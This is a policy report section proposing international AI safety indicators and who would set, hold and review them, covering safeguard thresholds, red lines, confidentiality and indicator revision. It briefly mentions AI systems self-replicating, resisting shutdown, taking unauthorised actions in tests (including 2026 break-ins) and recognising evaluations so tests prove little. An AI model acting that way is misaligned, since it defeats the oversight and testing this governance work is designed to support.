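Seven of the 13 indicators measure preparedness, such as whether a law or an audit exists. The other six measure how people and systems perform in tests, exercises or routine work. None sets a target for the number of incidents.

The framework omits a target for fewer incidents because such a target would penalise countries for better reporting, as the scoring in the *Global Index for AI Safety* does. Regulators should publish incident counts alongside figures on how many people use AI, but should not set a target for those counts until reporting has stabilised.

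Governments can act on preparedness indicators immediately, but can also meet them without making anyone safer. Performance indicators fall between preparedness and outcomes. A four-hour shutdown in a surprise exercise is better evidence than a plan that a government could handle a real emergency, though it is not proof.

Researchers could test the framework's preparedness indicators against common harms. After five years, they could check whether countries that did well on Goals 2 and 4 had contained AI-enabled fraud or cyberattacks faster than similar countries that did badly. An indicator that isn't linked to faster containment should be considered for removal, but not removed automatically, because it might still matter for rarer dangers.

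### When a fixed target becomes too easy

A target to halve poverty means much the same in the last year of a framework as in the first, but what it takes to protect a model changes as models become more capable. A safeguard that takes experts ten hours to defeat may be adequate for a model that could help with little more than petty fraud, but it would be alarmingly weak for one that could help to attack a power grid.

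Indicator 3.2 therefore divides the measured time by the time required for a model with those capabilities. The figures below are invented.

| | Model released in 2028 | Model released in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous task it can help with | Common fraud | Attack on a power grid |
| Time experts needed to defeat its safeguards | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Time required for that capability | 5 hours | 100 hours |
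| Ratio | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Safeguards have become four times as strong when measured in hours. The ratio classifies both models correctly, whereas a fixed target of 20 hours would fail the 2028 model, which has enough protection, and pass the 2030 model, which has far too little.

Moving thresholds also create problems. Somebody has to choose the required times without any settled science for doing so. A developer would benefit if its model looked less capable than it is, since a weaker model needs less protection. Independent testers would therefore have to measure capability and safeguards together and try hard to draw out everything the model can do. Governments might also complain that their scores had fallen even though they had done nothing wrong.

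The custodian could answer that complaint by publishing the whole schedule in advance and linking it to test results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular model. It should also publish the hours themselves. Otherwise readers could not tell whether a ratio fell because safeguards weakened or because models became more capable.

Fixed targets still suit laws, exercises and access to testing, where the task changes more slowly. Even there, a 2030 deadline is far off given how fast AI develops. A review every two years would let governments bring deadlines forward.

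### Does a catastrophic risk need a limit instead?

Supporters of red lines could object to the whole exercise. They could argue that governments should set a limit that nobody may cross, and that a target for gradual progress implies that some crossings are acceptable. Vaccinating 90 per cent of a country's children keeps most of them safe, but if 90 per cent of AI developers keep their most dangerous systems under control, the remaining 10 per cent could still cause a catastrophe for everyone.

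The same compliance rate can correspond to very different levels of risk. Suppose there are 20 frontier developers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. Now suppose that 18 of them adopt perfect safeguards, so compliance is 90 per cent. The chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent, if the other two still have a 1 per cent risk each. If those two are also the most reckless, with a 3 per cent risk each, it is 46 per cent.

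The same figures show that partial progress is worthwhile, since 18 per cent is far better than 87, but no government would accept an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe as success. The objection is therefore right for the gravest dangers, where the target has to be zero breaches from the first day.

A limit still needs indicators, because somebody must find out whether a developer has crossed it. Outsiders could do that much more easily for some of the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* than for others.

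| Possible red line | What testers could measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation | How often it succeeds in a sealed environment | Nobody has defined "significantly" |
| AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Time taken in surprise drills | Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model |
| AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | How much further people get with the model than without it | Testers cannot safely let anyone complete the task |
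| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Very little | Governments keep their command systems secret |

Testing can also never show that a breach is impossible. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 per cent. Lowering this bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even those would prove little if the model recognised the tests. IDAIS would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that they will not cross a red line, whether through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This would demand much more than a government's duty to report a statistic, and it would require law.

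A framework can contain both limits and targets if it keeps them separate. Each developer should either pass or fail each limit, and these results should be left out of any average. Any breach should be reported ahead of all other results, as the most urgent failings are in aviation audits. Targets suit slower work such as training inspectors, passing laws and building test centres. Without this work, the only evidence that developers had stayed within a limit would be their own word.

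The remaining worry is that governments opposed to limits could cite rising scores on laws and exercises as proof that they are already dealing with the problem. The organisers of the red lines campaign believe bans are the minimum that rival states can agree on, because every state wants to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. They may be right, but a year of campaigning has not produced an agreement, and the test centres will take years to build. Governments could start building them now while negotiating the limits, provided that nobody reports partial compliance with a limit, such as 93 per cent, as "on track".

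## Who would set the targets, hold the data and review the results?

An AI safety framework would need someone to choose its target levels, collect test results that companies want to keep private, and tell governments when they miss the targets. No international body does all of this for AI. The SDG framework divides the work into four jobs.

| Job | Who does it for the SDGs | What an AI equivalent would need |
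|---|---|---|
| Agreeing targets | UN General Assembly | Authority to commit governments |
| Defining indicators | IAEG-SDGs | People who know how to test AI models |
| Compiling and checking data | Custodian agencies | Access to developers' data, and a record of keeping secrets |
| Reviewing countries | High-level Political Forum | Publicity, and independence from the countries under review |

Combining the jobs in one body is risky, as the World Bank's altered Doing Business data showed.

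### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly set out its mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted that August. The panel synthesises existing research in one report a year, plus shorter briefs. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may not cover military AI.

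The panel therefore cannot recommend a target level, and it has no power to run tests or demand data. It also could not assess a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. But it could advise on whether an indicator measures what it is supposed to, since that is a scientific question.

In its preliminary report of July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own models. Government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, so the public has to rely on developers' goodwill. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools, and others track only inputs. A planned brief on the effectiveness of these instruments could help decide which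 preparedness indicators are worth keeping.

Critics doubt that the panel is independent enough. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and has published no declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that donors influenced the report. They also object that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, then relies on developers' evidence for its own claims about capabilities. The panel may have had little choice, but it could have explained how it allowed for this.

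Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raises another conflict of interest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*: four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. He also says developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed any such influence. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. This makes them less likely to disown the findings, but it is slow and lets them weaken the text.

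Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. The panel does state elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of some harms, so the definition may matter less than Salvaggio suggests. An indicator could have the same problem. For example, the 2026 break-ins would appear in a count of unauthorised actions by AI agents as the models' behaviour. Staff had also connected the tests to the internet by mistake, so investigators should record both causes.

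### What the Geneva meeting produced

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

The Dialogue did not produce any targets. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four mentions testing frontier models or preventing loss of control.

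Governments' priorities help to explain this. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A framework that gave poorer countries only reporting duties would probably fail in this forum.

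Some participants did ask for measurement. The South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries, called for "measurable progress" backed by money. Costa Rica made a more detailed proposal, according to a United Nations transcript. It wanted countries to agree on terminology, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting, and to work towards recognising one another's tests. Statisticians need these things before they can write an indicator.

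The second Dialogue, on 3–4 May 2027 in New York, is a better opportunity. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) explains that the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". Those talks feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Diplomats could use them to name a few goals and ask experts to draft the indicators. This would repeat the order of work used for the SDGs, unless the experts could comment before governments fixed the goals' wording. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026) proposed going further by annexing a common framework for testing frontier AI to a global roadmap.

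Neither body is permanent. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, and the panel's members serve until 2029. The General Assembly may decide at the 2027 review whether either body continues. A custodian agency needs to last longer than that, because a trend takes years to measure.

### The institutes' network and the OECD

The people who know most about testing models work in the AI safety institutes. The institutes' international network began in November 2024. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, its members removed "safety" from its name and made Britain the coordinator. The narrower focus on measurement may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, since the American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name earlier that year.

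The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a loose group. Under its founding mission statement, members planned to share results from their own tests only "as appropriate". They have also run tests together, including one, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not name the United States among the participants in that test. The institutes could define indicators for testing and security now, but China is not in the network, so Chinese developers would have reason to dismiss the results as foreign.

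The OECD is better suited to compiling data. It employs statisticians, monitors AI incidents and hosts a voluntary scheme, created by the G7, in which developers describe how they manage risks. Tanner and colleagues report that the scheme was widened in May 2026 to draw on more data sources, but that the G7's leaders did not mention it at their June summit. In its submission to the Geneva meeting, the OECD (2026) offered to help make countries' approaches compatible. It also works with non-member countries through the Global Partnership on AI, whose council met in New Delhi in February (GPAI, 2026), but China belongs to neither the OECD nor the partnership.

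### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among them, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July.

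Chinese officials present WAICO as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. It has no record of testing models or publishing statistics, and no Western country has joined. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. That judgement may be premature for an organisation a few months old. WAICO could eventually help its members with training and incident reporting, and it might persuade governments that distrust the OECD to supply data. It would need to use the same definitions as everyone else to avoid creating a second, incompatible set of figures.

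### Where governments stand

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the panel without a vote, but in early 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and America's European allies in favour. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach" and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. President Trump took the same position in his speech to the UN in September.

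The American government wants to know what frontier models can do and is willing to restrict them. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. The country's AI institute has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tucker and colleagues note that an export-control directive, also in June 2026, made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. The government therefore objects more to foreign authority over American companies than to measurement or control.

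China supports a leading role for the UN and has its own plans for shared measurement. During the Geneva meetings, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. In November the World Internet Conference called on countries to coordinate tests so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Neither proposal commits the Chinese government to giving foreign testers access to Chinese developers.

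The EU's representative in Geneva asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline, but the EU has postponed its own AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Technical work continues despite these disputes. The United States is still in the institutes' network, which finished its first guide in July. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI around President Xi's visit to the White House in September. Agreeing on tests may still be slow. In 2026, even Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies with similar expertise, did not conclude a deal to test each other's public models, though they came close.

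| Candidate | Expertise | Access to confidential data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Broad, but runs no tests | None | Voted against its members | Voted in favour |
| Global Dialogue | Mostly diplomatic | None | Sent working-level officials | Supports a central UN role |
| Institutes' network | Strongest on testing | Through members' agreements with developers | Member | Not a member |
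| OECD | Strongest on statistics | What companies volunteer | Member | Not a member |
| WAICO | Not yet known | None known | Has not signed | Founder and host |

No candidate could do all four jobs, and only the UN bodies are open to both the United States and China. In the most workable division, the General Assembly would agree the targets, using the Dialogue to prepare them. Testers from the institutes' network and from China would define the indicators, and the panel would comment publicly on their methods. A small secretariat, perhaps with staff on loan from the OECD, would compile the data. The Dialogue could then review countries, if governments renew it.

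### Keeping sensitive results confidential

Publishing a full test report might help criminals get around a model's safeguards, or reveal to rivals how a company trained it. Publishing only what developers approve would be worse, because they could hide poor results.

| Option | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | The purpose, method and score, but not dangerous questions or successful attacks | Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly |
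| Aggregated reporting | An average or range for several developers | Rivals may deduce one company's result |
| Delayed publication | The full result, once the developer has fixed the flaw | Some flaws have no fix |
| Inspection by a trusted body | Whether the developer met the standard | The public has to trust the inspectors |

The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to share as much as possible but withhold material such as biological or cyber test questions.

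Aggregation is standard practice for official statistics, but it protects confidentiality poorly with so few companies. Suppose three developers take part and the secretariat publishes an average of eight serious security flaws per developer, or 24 in total. If the first developer had three flaws and the second had six, the two could share their figures and work out that the third had 15. Publishing a range, such as "five to ten", would make this harder but could also hide a real change.

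Inspection suits the most sensitive results. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine nuclear sites, keep most of the details secret and publish a yearly conclusion on each country. AI inspectors could likewise read a developer's logs at the developer's offices and publish only whether the developer passed. Nuclear inspectors, however, get their authority from treaties and can weigh and count the material they check.

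Several heads of frontier developers have called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make this credible. Developers should not own the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they publish and should disclose how much access they had. Under the payment rule, a company could still choose its evaluators and pay them a flat fee. A framework should therefore assign evaluators at random and pay them centrally, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

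The US and Chinese governments would both find it hard to accept foreign inspectors. As a compromise, each country's institute could test domestic developers, and a foreign institute could repeat a random sample of the tests in the host's secure facility.

Secrecy can also make an indicator impossible to calculate. The American order uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". If the list stays secret, outsiders can count the models that were tested but not the models that should have been, so they can't calculate the share tested. The secretariat would have to keep its own public list of developers and releases.

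### Changing an indicator without hiding a failure

The SDG indicators get a full review only about every five years, which is too slow for AI. A study cited by the UN panel found that the length of some software tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow about 380-fold to 33,000-fold in five years, so a test that was demanding at the start would be useless long before the review.

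Frequent changes create a different danger. A government that expects to miss a target could propose a narrower definition of "incident" the year before results are due. The following rule would allow quick revision while making that harder:

1. **Agree the trigger in advance.** For example, testers must replace a test within six months if most frontier models score above 95 per cent on it.
2. **Separate the measure from the target.** The technical group may replace a test. Only governments may change the level or date, and making a target easier takes a two-thirds vote and published reasons.
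3. **Never rewrite a result.** A new definition applies only to later periods, and a missed target stays on the record as missed.
4. **Run both versions once.** Testers use the old and new tests on the same models.
5. **Do not count a gap as success.** If an indicator stops working, the secretariat marks the target "not measured" until a replacement is ready.

The fourth step matters because a change of test can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose that in 2028 AI agents take unauthorised actions in 20 of every 1,000 runs of the old test and in 80 of every 1,000 runs of a harder new one. In 2029 the rate on the new test falls to 60. Comparing 20 with 60 would suggest that the rate had tripled, but on the new test it fell by a quarter. The equivalent rate on the old test is 20 × 60 ÷ 80, or 15 per 1,000. A government could also switch to an easier test and claim the lower rate as progress.

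The conversion assumes that results on the two tests would have changed in proportion, which becomes less likely as models change. After the test has been replaced several times, the secretariat should show a break in the series instead of one continuous line, which would look more precise than it is.

A two-thirds vote would lock in bad targets to some extent, and governments might complain about that. But a target that is too hard does limited damage if everyone can read why countries missed it. Countries would have little reason to work towards a target if anyone could relax it at the last minute.

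### Every country, or only the hosts?

The argument for starting with a small group is that most frontier AI comes from two countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Organisations in the two countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models. An agreement between these two governments would cover far more of the danger than one among the other 191 UN members.

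A small group could also move faster and keep secrets more easily. At Belém, nearly 200 governments had to agree on a list of climate indicators, and many objected to the result. About ten host states could agree on one security test, try it and correct it within a year.

But host states would be judging their own industries. They might choose easy tests, or agree to be lenient with each other's companies. People elsewhere would have no say, although a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI could harm them just as much. In an interview in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026), Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel, argued that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could. A group limited to host states would also lose the leverage that importing countries have over developers.

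The small group does not exist yet, either. China is not in the institutes' network or the OECD, and the United States is not in WAICO. The new dialogue between the two countries is the most likely place to begin, perhaps with something narrow. Before it started, participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise had suggested cooperation on incidents involving open-weight models. Both countries have reason to want this, since neither can withdraw such a model once it has been released.

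The two designs can be combined. Host states would run the tests and protect the raw data, while the UN agreed the targets, published the results and reviewed every country's laws and emergency exercises. To keep them accountable, the host states would have to publish results every year, let other countries' experts observe a sample of tests, and admit any state that began to host a frontier developer.

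The United States would probably refuse to report to the UN at first, having voted against even an advisory panel. The secretariat could still fill in part of the American row from public sources, such as company disclosures, published tests and the incident summaries that California must issue from 2027. It should say that it compiled those figures itself and leave the rest of the row blank.
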